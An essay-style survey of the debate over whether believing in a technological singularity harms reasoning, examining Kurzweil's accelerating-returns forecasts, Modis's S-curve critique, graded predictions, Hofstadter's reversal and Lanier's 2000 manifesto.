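# Does Belief in a Technological Singularity Discourage Critical Thought? The Case Made by Critics and Defenders

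## What the singularity is and what its critics say it does to thinking

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period when greater-than-human intelligence causes changes that people cannot predict or control. Mathematicians, engineers and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and by 2026 the heads of some AI companies were claiming that it had already begun.

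People disagree about whether the singularity will happen and about how believing in it affects a person's reasoning. Critics say the belief makes people complacent, dogmatic or passive and distorts public debate about the future of intelligence. Defenders answer that the singularity is a hypothesis open to argument, that its own adherents have been its toughest critics, and that mockery discourages thought more than belief does.

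### Where the idea came from

The earliest record of the word "singularity" in this sense is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave the idea one sentence and did not mention a date or thinking machines.

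The focus on machines came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good had described the mechanism as early as 1959, according to a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The argument assumes that designing the next machine does not get harder faster than the designers get better, a premise Good did not defend in the 1965 passage.

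Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used the word "singularity" for the creation of intelligence greater than our own. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) claimed that people would soon create such intelligence and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

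The inventor Ray Kurzweil then gave the idea a more hopeful form. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, as people merge with their technology. In a set of questions and answers on the book, he puts the date at 2045. He bases the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially.

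Ulam's sentence became more definite as these writers repeated it. He had written only that a conversation "centered on" the subject, without saying who used the word "singularity". Vinge introduced the sentence as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, though he added that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Kurzweil wrote that von Neumann "was quoted as saying" it, and took it to mean that human progress is exponential. Eden (2016) wrote in *The Singularity Controversy*, a think-tank report for policymakers, that von Neumann had "forecasted the arrival" of the singularity. Careful authors make small slips like this on every subject, but this one shows how a tentative remark can become an authority's prediction without anyone adding evidence.

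Some definitions of the singularity conflict, but Eden finds three features in every careful account: acceleration, a break with the past that makes what follows impossible to foresee, and superintelligence. Superintelligence is an intelligence far above the best human minds in nearly every field. Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, describes a system that vastly exceeds human levels "in virtually all areas".

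Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence and usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary. Eden defines it as the point at which machines challenge humans across "a sufficiently wide range of capabilities", which leaves open how wide is sufficient. Recursive self-improvement is supposed to lead from AGI to superintelligence. AI systems would improve their own design or build their successors, and each round would help the next. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers describes this as each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines.

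Some writers call anyone who believes in a singularity a singularitarian, while others reserve the word for believers who also think people should act to bring it about safely. Kurzweil instead defines a singularitarian as someone who "understands the Singularity" and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. His wording leaves no room for someone who understands the hypothesis but is unconvinced by it. He also writes that truly understanding the singularity "inherently changes one's view of life in general", and his critics agree that the belief affects those who hold it.

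### Four charges

The complacency charge is that believers stop working on present problems or risks because they expect the singularity to resolve them. For example, Kurzweil answers the worry that longer lives will overcrowd the planet by predicting that nanotechnology will create enough wealth to supply a population of any conceivable size. If the wealth comes late, anyone who relied on that answer has no plan for food or housing. But in the same set of answers, Kurzweil also warns that a terrorist could engineer a virus, and says he asked Congress for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to defend against one. A single optimistic forecast is therefore weak evidence that someone has stopped worrying about risks.

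The dogmatism charge is that no evidence could change believers' minds about the singularity. Critics can point to the passage where Kurzweil attributes researchers' doubts to "scientist's pessimism", a condition in which people are so deep in the difficulties of their current work that they miss where it leads. A believer who accepts this diagnosis can dismiss any expert's objection as a symptom of it. In 1990, Kurzweil writes, biochemists who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. The diagnosis may well be right about them, but it does not answer other experts, who may have different reasons for doubt.

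The inevitability charge, made by some critics, is that the idea presents human choices as a process nobody controls. The plainest example is Vinge's statement that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argues that automation brings such economic and military advantage that a country which forbids the next step merely ensures that someone else takes it first. History can count against this claim about competition. Eden reports that scientists universally observed the voluntary moratorium on certain genetic experiments called for by the Asilomar conference of 1975, but doubts that a ban on AI research would go as well and expects it to drive the work underground. Vinge himself later qualifies his claim. He writes, "We are the initiators", and compares people to whoever sets off an avalanche, who cannot stop it but has some say in how it starts.

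Some critics argue that the idea of a singularity draws attention away from harms that AI does now. A believer might reason that because a superintelligence could end humanity, and nothing is worse than that, unfair hiring software can wait. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, reports that many prominent researchers regarded his basic views as implausible, or as a distraction from AI's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas. The profile gives as one reason that AI systems at the time could barely guide a robot to open a door. That reason was specific to 2015, so the objection now needs other support.

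Complacency and distraction are nearly opposite kinds of conduct, though they are easily confused. A researcher who spends her career on the danger of runaway AI is hardly complacent about it, but she may still be distracted from problems with hiring software.

### Two separate questions

Whether the singularity will happen is a question about machines and the world, separate from whether believing in it harms people's reasoning. All four charges could be correct or mistaken whether or not the singularity arrives. Evidence that it will not happen does little to show that belief in it harms reasoning, or the reverse, because a person can hold a true belief dogmatically or a false one critically.

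A person can be wrong about the singularity without being dogmatic. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, but Good had stated only a probability, so the failure doesn't show that he reasoned badly. By contrast, a reader who accepted Vinge's dates on trust in 1993 and has refused ever since to hear about obstacles would be dogmatic even if a superhuman machine appeared in 2029.

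Unlike the charge of dogmatism, the charge of distraction depends on what machines are likely to do. If an intelligence explosion is close and dangerous, moving effort towards it may be sensible, so a critic who calls this a distraction has assumed that it is either not close or not dangerous.

The most common way to confuse the two questions is the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by where it came from or why people hold it. Suppose that many believers fear death and find comfort in the promise of machines that will cure ageing. That might explain the belief, but it wouldn't show whether the machines will come. Both sides commit the fallacy when they explain why their opponents hold a view instead of arguing against it. Kurzweil's "scientist's pessimism" is one such explanation, and The New Yorker reports another from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute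 for Artificial Intelligence, who called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

The origins of a belief still have some value as evidence, however. If people would hold a belief whether or not it were true, because it consoles them or their salaries depend on it, then the number of people who hold it is no reason to accept it. An outsider can discount their testimony for that reason but still has to examine their arguments.

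### What would count as evidence

The claim that believing in the singularity harms reasoning is causal, which makes it hard to test. If many singularitarians are dogmatic, the belief might have made them so, or dogmatic people might be drawn to the idea. The best evidence would come from studies that follow the same people before and after they come to believe, or that compare believers with similar nonbelievers. Without such studies, critics have to rely on what believers write and do.

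Readers can check whether believers in the singularity name results that would change their minds. I. J. Good's approach to religion shows why this matters. According to a Gizmodo article, Good disbelieved in God but, as a Bayesian statistician, assigned a small positive probability to God's existence so that he could learn from new data. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of the singularity has odds of 9 to 1. Evidence that is five times as likely if there will be no singularity cuts those odds to 9 to 5, or about 64 per cent. Someone who is 100 per cent sure has infinite odds, which such evidence cannot reduce.

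Vinge does fairly well by this standard. He wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, the performance curves of computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers had failed to automate increasingly complex design work. He also gave dates that readers can check, writing that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He did so because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and people can keep postponing a forecast of "within thirty years" indefinitely.

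Naming a test means little if the believer ignores the result, so it also matters how believers revise their forecasts. When a predicted date passes, a believer can admit the error and look for the faulty assumption, or quietly announce a new date with the same argument. Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something, so a new date is not in itself a bad sign. A critic should ask what the believer learned, and whether the believer ever changes the forecast as much in response to unwelcome news as to welcome news.

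How people treat dissent also helps show whether they are dogmatic. People who hold an idea critically tend to answer objections and sometimes publish them. Eden and his fellow editors put a short rebuttal after each essay in their 2013 collection *Singularity Hypotheses* and gave one part of the book to critics, including a chapter that calls the belief fideistic, meaning held on faith without support from argument or observation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published as a book a debate in which the economist Robin Hanson disputes the views of its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Publishing criticism shows that a group tolerates it, but doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

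Whether believers are complacent about risk shows in where they put their time and money and what precautions they ask for. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues state in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. If the institute's work matched that aim, it was not complacent, at least about that risk. Conduct is also evidence on the charge that believers see the outcome as inevitable. People who think nobody can alter the outcome have little reason to propose rules, safeguards or delays, so a believer who campaigns for them is at least not acting like a fatalist.

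Critics who say talk of the singularity distracts people from present harms need evidence about the public, which is the hardest kind to get. Showing that newspapers write about superintelligence is easy, but critics also have to show that this interest took coverage, research money or legislators' time away from present harms. Attention to one subject may not reduce attention to the other, since a reader alarmed by a story about rogue machines may go on to read about faulty ones. Comparing the number of articles or grants on each subject before and after interest in the singularity rose would help to settle the question.

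Sceptics should face the same tests. No evidence could change the mind of a sceptic who puts the probability of a singularity at exactly zero, just as none could change the mind of a believer who puts it at 100 per cent. Sceptics can also say in advance which achievements would change their view, and admit it when a machine does something they said it could not. Kurzweil complains that they treat whatever AI still does badly as something only humans will ever do well, and recalls that Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. One lost match does not oblige a sceptic to accept the singularity, but a sceptic whose view never changed after a long run of such surprises would seem to have the same fault that sceptics find in believers.

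Sceptics, too, have sometimes answered dissent with name-calling instead of argument. Eden's examples include the phrase "Rapture of the Nerds" and an American think-tank's description of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as "fear-mongering luddites". He thinks such language makes the debate look illegitimate, and he asks for a reasoned and well-informed debate instead. He ends his report by warning against leaving the subject to "opinionated philistines".

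## Kurzweil's accelerating curve and his dated predictions

Ray Kurzweil predicts the date of the singularity from what he claims is a law of history, so his work is a good test of the dogmatism charge. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes his forecast that an AI will by 2029 be able to "do everything that any human being can do". By 2045, he says, people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they created.

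### The law step by step

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) begins by arguing that technological progress is a feedback process, in which engineers use the best tools they have to make better ones, so each stage speeds up the next. He adds that people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up progress further.

No single technology can grow like this forever. Kurzweil says that progress within one method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off as engineers exhaust the method's potential. They then turn to another method, which begins its own S-curve. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge, he describes the result as a cascade of S-curves. He claims that together they trace an exponential curve, which rises by the same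 factor in every equal period of time.

Kurzweil's main example is computing. He counts five paradigms, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 American census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He plots 49 machines and finds that the computing speed a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth paradigm. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

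He also gives a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = kW, whose solution is the exponential W = W₀e^(kt). He then adds that spending on computing grows exponentially too, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising, a pattern he calls double exponential growth. (The formula he prints for this has the square of time in its exponent, which is slower than a true double exponential, although his assumptions do imply one.)

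The model gives exponential growth because Kurzweil assumed that knowledge always produces further advances at the same rate. If each advance instead makes the next one harder to find, so that W grows at a rate proportional only to the square root of V, the same algebra gives growth with the square of time, which is far slower. Kurzweil therefore has to rely on the historical data to show that the rate stays constant, because the model only assumes it.

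Kurzweil's date for human-level AI starts from an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. Even a tenfold underestimate would delay the date by just over three years if computing power per dollar doubles every year. Kurzweil accepts that powerful hardware alone does not make a machine intelligent, and he expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain.

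Kurzweil's second date, 2045, requires a billionfold increase in effective intelligence, or about thirty doublings. If machines match people in 2029, that means one doubling roughly every six months. This is faster than the yearly doubling he reported for computing in 2001, so his prediction can hold only if the growth rate keeps rising.

### Why a good fit proves little

An S-curve and an exponential look almost the same early on. In the standard S-curve, the logistic, the rate of growth is proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth remaining. Near the start almost all the growth remains, so the second factor barely changes and the curve behaves like an exponential.

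If a technology starts at 1 per cent of its eventual ceiling, after n doubling periods an exponential curve puts it at 2^n per cent of the ceiling, while an S-curve puts it at 2^n/(99 + 2^n) of the ceiling.

| Doubling periods | S-curve, % of ceiling | Exponential, % of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 256 |

After three doublings, the exponential curve and the curve that levels off differ by half a percentage point, which a small measurement error could hide. After eight, the exponential curve has passed two and a half times the other curve's ceiling, and the other has slowed down. A forecaster at the third doubling doesn't know where the ceiling is, and both curves fit the data so far.

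The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis builds his case on this ambiguity. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve. He calculates that the exponential is 15 per cent above the S-curve once the process has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, and he takes this as the point where nobody could confuse the two.

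Modis also attacks Kurzweil's use of the phrase "knee of the curve". Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the knee, the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and after which it soon turns explosive. But an exponential has no knee, because it multiplies by the same factor in every period and is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The bend that people see on an ordinary chart depends on the range of the vertical axis. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year seems to start rising around year six if the axis runs to 1,000, and around year sixteen if it runs to a million.

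Kurzweil reasonably answers that the knee lies in a technology's consequences. In 2006 he granted that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", and gave the early internet as his example. When the network doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, but doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed how people lived. On this account, the knee is when a technology becomes big enough to matter, and a forecaster can't find it from the curve alone.

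Modis accepts that definition for the sake of argument and tries to use it against Kurzweil. He estimates that technologies begin to matter when they reach between 7 and 13 per cent of their ceiling, so at most a fourteenfold increase remains. In one of his three cases, American oil, cumulative production stood at about 7 per cent of its fitted ceiling in the early 1930s, by which time cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. Computing, another of the three, fits the rule badly. Modis himself says that the number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled every two years for four decades. Computers were already changing offices in 1990, and eleven more doublings by 2012 would be a roughly two-thousandfold increase.

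### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's most ambitious evidence is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* that runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the years by ten. The events fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

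Kurzweil's line stops about thirty years before his book came out. Kevin Drum (2005), a Washington Monthly blogger who agreed with much of Kurzweil's thesis, extended the line to the month before his post. On the extended line, major inventions should already have been arriving about a week apart. Drum asked why the singularity was still forty years away instead of imminent.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, argues that any chart measuring time backwards from the present must end at the present, so the rush of events always seems to peak "now". In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay from The Technium, his online book in progress, he says that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was due that year.

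Suppose, for example, that someone in 2005 lists events from 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago. The gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years, which form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Someone in 1800 who also remembers recent times in more detail lists events from the years 800, 1700, 1790 and 1799. The gaps and the line are the same. Both lists end in a burst of change around the writer's own lifetime.

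But Kelly's point depends on the second author choosing new events. If someone in 2105 redraws the 2005 list without adding to it, the events lie 1,100, 200, 110 and 101 years back, and the line bends sharply downwards. So the axes determine where the chart ends without guaranteeing a straight line. A straight line could come from real acceleration or from people's habit of remembering recent events in more detail, and readers cannot tell which from the chart.

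People had drawn this conclusion from other curves before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and even then must check that new methods are available to sustain the trend. He said the milestone chart was meant only to show that evolution and technology have accelerated in the past. That rule is fair, but it removes most of the chart's value as a forecast, even though the title "Countdown to Singularity" suggests that the chart is one.

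The chart is not even good evidence for exponential growth. On those axes, a straight line of that slope means the gap before the next event is a fixed fraction of the time left until the chart's end date, so change would become infinitely fast on that date. Exponential growth never becomes infinitely fast, as Kurzweil himself pointed out to Drum.

The biologist PZ Myers made a different objection on his blog, Pharyngula, arguing that Kurzweil had picked the events arbitrarily. The chart partly supports him. It lists the computer and the personal computer as two events, but combines the first complex cells and the first many-celled organisms into a single point, and does the same with the telephone, electricity and radio. Splitting recent events and combining old ones can make change appear to accelerate greatly.

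Kurzweil replies to this kind of objection in his book. He plotted fifteen lists of key events, from sources that include the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend in all of them. This makes it unlikely that he rigged the selection. But the compilers could still share a bias, since they all lived in the twentieth century or later and knew far more about recent events than about remote ones. The lists may also not all be independent, because two of them are by Modis, who compiled his milestones from thirteen sources.

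### Modis's rival curve

Modis grouped the events from his sources into 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil published as clearer evidence of the same acceleration. Modis himself concluded from these milestones that change was about to slow down.

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) estimates how much complexity each milestone added. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one, so a milestone followed sooner by the next added more complexity. He then fits an exponential and an S-curve to the results. Both describe the past about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the most recent point.

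If progress followed the exponential curve, five more milestones should have arrived in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, whereas the S-curve puts the next two in about 2033 and 2078. Modis sees no event since the 1990s that compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and concludes that the exponential has failed.

This is a better test than most in the dispute because the two curves gave different dates. But Modis made one of the forecasts and also judged what counts as a milestone. He prepared the analysis for a symposium in September 2021, before AI systems that converse and write software came into wide use. A judge in 2026 could well count those systems as a milestone. That would be evidence against the S-curve, which predicted no milestone before 2033, but four of the milestones predicted by the exponential would still be missing.

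Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, accepts that new S-curves follow old ones, but says that periods of slow growth separate them. He also argues that a series of S-curves fits inside a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil replies that this larger limit is remote, because he calculates that the capacity of matter and energy to support computation will not constrain progress in this century.

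Kurzweil's more general reply to his critics is that they think linearly. He says people project the recent pace of change forwards because any short piece of an exponential looks straight. Some forecasters do make this mistake. Kurzweil recalls a Nobel laureate on a panel who dismissed worries about self-replicating nanomachines because they were a hundred years away. He answered that a century of progress at the current rate would take only twenty-five years if the rate doubled every decade. But this reply does not answer Modis, who agrees that progress follows a curve and disputes only which curve fits.

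Some critics do read Kurzweil uncharitably. He wrote that the twentieth century amounted to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the world would make another twenty years' worth in fourteen years and then the same again in seven. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, says this reasoning soon becomes absurd if taken literally. If each period took half as long as the last, the periods would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's stated rule is that the rate doubles every decade, and under that rule progress never becomes infinite. The third period would last between four and five years and the fourth more than three.

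Some of Modis's own forecasts have also been inaccurate. In 2005 he fitted S-curves to internet use and put the American ceiling at 72 per cent of the population. Outside America and the European Union he expected use to rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent within ten years, though he added that it would eventually grow much further as poorer countries built the infrastructure. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people were online. An S-curve suits internet use, because growth must stop once everyone is online, but Modis set the ceiling far too low.

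Modis's complaint about Kurzweil's statistics is stronger. Kurzweil judged his exponential fits by how closely they correlated with the data. Modis points out that two straight lines, one nearly vertical and the other nearly flat, correlate perfectly even though one is a useless description of the other. When he refitted the figures for American economic output and measured the size of the errors, the S-curve did about three times better than the exponential. In *The Singularity Myth* he accuses Kurzweil of "para-science", work that lacks precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of error.

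### How the predictions scored

The argument about curves may never end, but Kurzweil also made many dated predictions. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Counting the first two groups together, he claimed a success rate of 86 per cent.

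In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published an independent grading of the book's forecasts for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements and had volunteers rate each on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A little over two-fifths of the ratings were true or weakly true, and slightly under half were false or weakly false. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 of the book's statements about 2019. This time more than half the ratings were false outright, and about a quarter were true or weakly true.

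Two-fifths is a decent score, because most of these statements described particular products and habits ten years ahead. A guesser would get few of them right, compared with about half of a set of yes-or-no questions. Armstrong credited Kurzweil with good accuracy but poor judgement of his own accuracy. The gap between 86 per cent and two-fifths bears more directly on the dogmatism charge than either number alone, because someone who scores his own failures as successes has less reason to revise his method.

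Part of the gap comes from vague wording, which graders can interpret differently. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that they would be available in five to ten years, citing work on a gene that controls fat storage. Powerful weight-loss drugs came into wide use in the early 2020s, but they work mainly by reducing appetite. A strict grader would mark Kurzweil wrong about the date and the mechanism, while a generous one would say that he came much closer than Watson.

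Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts were graded much worse than his ten-year ones, mostly because he expected too much. For example, he expected people to routinely use displays built into glasses and contact lenses by 2019. Kurzweil says that people overestimate what technology can do in the short term and underestimate what it can do in the long term, because they ignore exponential growth. If he had corrected for that error, his twenty-year forecasts should have held up about as well as his ten-year ones. This matters for his later predictions, including a singularity in 2045, which was again about twenty years away when he reaffirmed the date in 2024. Still, he could be wrong about consumer gadgets and right about the growth of computing, since a gadget also needs buyers.

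Kurzweil could also turn out to be right about human-level AI for reasons he did not expect. In his reply to Kelly, he said that researchers would work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years and then apply them to computers. Those twenty years have passed, and neuroscientists are nowhere near a full account of the brain. The AI systems of 2026 came mostly from training large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Kurzweil allowed for other sources of intelligent software, so his forecast for 2029 remains open, but his preferred route has not produced human-level AI.

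### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was one of Kurzweil's best-known critics. In a 2007 interview with American Scientist, he called the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas", and complained that the two were hard to separate because both men were clever. He had no objection in principle to thinking machines, but he believed that they were a very long way off and that Kurzweil underestimated how much there was to understand about the mind.

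At the start of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil took up a related suggestion by Hofstadter that human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's plainly is. He replied that scientists had already modelled neurons and substantial regions of the brain, and that the models were quickly becoming more complex. This shows that people can understand parts of the brain, but it leaves open whether they can understand the whole.

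In a 2023 podcast interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, Hofstadter said he had changed his mind. He had expected machines to need hundreds of years to approach the human mind, but the progress of AI systems such as ChatGPT had made some of his core beliefs collapse, and he now feared that such systems would soon eclipse people. He still did not admire them, and that summer he published an essay in The Atlantic deploring GPT-4's attempt to imitate his writing.

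Hofstadter's reversal is good evidence that he thinks critically, since he changed his mind when events surprised him. It also gives some support to Kurzweil's claim that experts underestimate long-term progress. It gives much less support to the law of accelerating returns, because the performance of particular systems changed Hofstadter's mind after the milestone chart had failed to persuade him for years. A person can expect human-level AI soon without believing that all technology follows a single curve.

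Kelly's objection is limited too, because an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described could still happen even if the milestone chart is worthless. A reader commenting on Kelly's 2026 essay about the chart pointed out that a smooth curve can hide a sudden change in how things work, much as water cools steadily and then freezes. In a reply, someone who appears to be Kelly agreed and said that such a change could come "any day now".

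### Could anything refute the law?

Kurzweil's conduct counts against the charge of dogmatism. He gave dates that readers can check, and he has not postponed the 2029 date as it came closer. He answered Drum and Kelly directly and conceded that an exponential has no special point. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chapter replying to fourteen kinds of objection.

The law itself is harder to test than the dates. Fast growth in a technology confirms it, but if growth stalls, Kurzweil can say that one S-curve has ended and the next has yet to begin. The Long Now Foundation (2005) summarised a talk in which he showed growth with no overall slowing, "since new paradigms always arise". That claim sets no time limit, so he could explain thirty years without growth in the same way as ten, unless someone says beforehand how long a gap between paradigms may last.

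Which technologies the law covers is also unclear. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that it applies to "all of technology", but in his 2006 reply to Kelly he wrote of the exponential growth of information technologies. A commenter on LessWrong's *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* observes that top speeds in aerospace stopped growing quickly once people reached space, while DNA sequencing sped up. Anyone who counts sequencing as evidence for the law should also count aerospace as evidence against it. A believer who excludes aerospace because it is not an information technology needs a reason other than that it stalled.

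Kurzweil also stretches the law well beyond what his data could support. Fisher and Severini trace how he turned a pattern in computer hardware into a story of growing order that runs from the Big Bang to a universe saturated with intelligence. He calls the singularity humanity's "destiny", and many critics find this religious. *Googling the Future* accuses him of mistaking temporary and local trends for a metaphysical principle, and of devaluing people's ability to shape technology. But it also calls technological forecasting in general "essentially fraudulent", which is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil getting about two-fifths of his ten-year predictions right.

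The dogmatism charge is therefore weak against Kurzweil's dates and fairly strong against the broad form of his law. A narrower form would be easy to test. Kurzweil's rule for extending a trend requires that suitable new methods exist and will not run out, a condition that can fail. His claim about what $1,000 of computing would buy in 2023 was specific enough to be proved wrong. To make the whole law testable, he would have to choose a measure of progress in advance and say how many years without growth would convince him that the law was false.

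## Jaron Lanier's 2000 manifesto and the argument from human agency

Jaron Lanier asked what happens to people while they wait, if they expect machines to become wiser than they are. Readers can check Kurzweil's predictions when the dates he gave arrive, but doing so won't answer Lanier's question.

Lanier was a pioneer of virtual reality and a friend of many of the people he criticised. In September 2000 he published *One Half a Manifesto* on Edge, a website where scientists and writers respond to one another's work. The essay attacks an outlook that Lanier (2000) calls "cybernetic totalism". He chose the title because a whole manifesto would also have promoted the computer culture he liked. The American Prospect observed that the essay sets out to deflate a theory, whereas most manifestos proclaim one.

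### The six beliefs

Cybernetics is the study of systems that regulate themselves by feedback, as a thermostat does. Lanier admires it as a metaphor and objects to people who treat it as the only way to understand anything. He attributes six beliefs to them:

1. Patterns of information are the best and final way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or does not matter.
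4. Something like Darwin's theory of evolution is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed and size.
6. Computers will soon overwhelm people and take command of life and matter, perhaps around 2020, and being human afterwards will be impossible or unrecognisable.

The sixth belief is a version of the singularity. Lanier thinks it follows almost inevitably from the others, but someone can hold that the mind is a pattern of information and still expect that nobody will build a mind for three hundred years. Lanier partly recognizes this, since he wonders whether the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom he counts among the sharpest advocates of the earlier beliefs, accepts the last one. Dennett's reply on Edge suggested that he did not accept all of it. According to Du Pasquier (2002), in a mailing-list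 post, Dennett called the hope of achieving physical immortality soon through cell repair a foolish technocratic fantasy.

### How belief might lower standards

Lanier says his main objection to believing in AI is practical, because the belief produces bad software now. He starts from Alan Turing's thought experiment, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't tell, the usual conclusion is that the machine has become intelligent. Lanier points out that the judge may instead have become less intelligent, since the test measures the difference between person and machine, and a change in either can reduce it.

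He never sets out the rest of the argument in one place, but it has four steps:

1. People expect computers to become intelligent, so they excuse a program's present flaws.
2. They change their own behaviour to suit the program instead of demanding a better one.
3. Because they have adapted, the program appears to work well.
4. They then defer to it, and nobody feels responsible for what it does.

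Lanier's main example is the American credit rating. He writes that people borrow money they don't need because they know the rating programs will give them a higher score for it. He says that we thereby "make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart".

Lanier's credit-rating example shows that people adapt to software, but not that belief in AI makes them do it. Someone who thinks the rating program is idiotic has the same reason to borrow to raise a credit score as someone who admires it, since the lender will look at the score either way. Lanier adds that Americans kept trusting the ratings during an epidemic of personal bankruptcies when unemployment was low. That would be strong evidence against the programs if people with high scores were going bankrupt about as often as people with low ones, but he doesn't say whether they were.

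He also blames belief in AI for the features of Microsoft Word and PowerPoint that guessed what a user wanted to type. Almost everyone he asked hated them, and he never met a Microsoft engineer who could turn them off completely on his computer. These users were stuck with someone else's decision and had not lowered their own standards. So the argument works better if it applies to the beliefs of the designers who build such features and the managers who buy them, while everyone else has to adapt regardless of their own beliefs.

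Lanier also makes a version of the complacency charge. He writes that "fetishizing" Moore's law leads researchers to think faster hardware will overcome every difficulty, so they stop trying to understand the problems in front of them. In 2000, a program that indexed the files on his laptop ran overnight. Ten years earlier, the same job had taken about an hour on a far worse laptop. One reason for the slowdown was that disk capacity had grown more than connection speed. If a disk holds a hundred times as much but the connection is only ten times as fast, reading the whole disk takes ten times as long.

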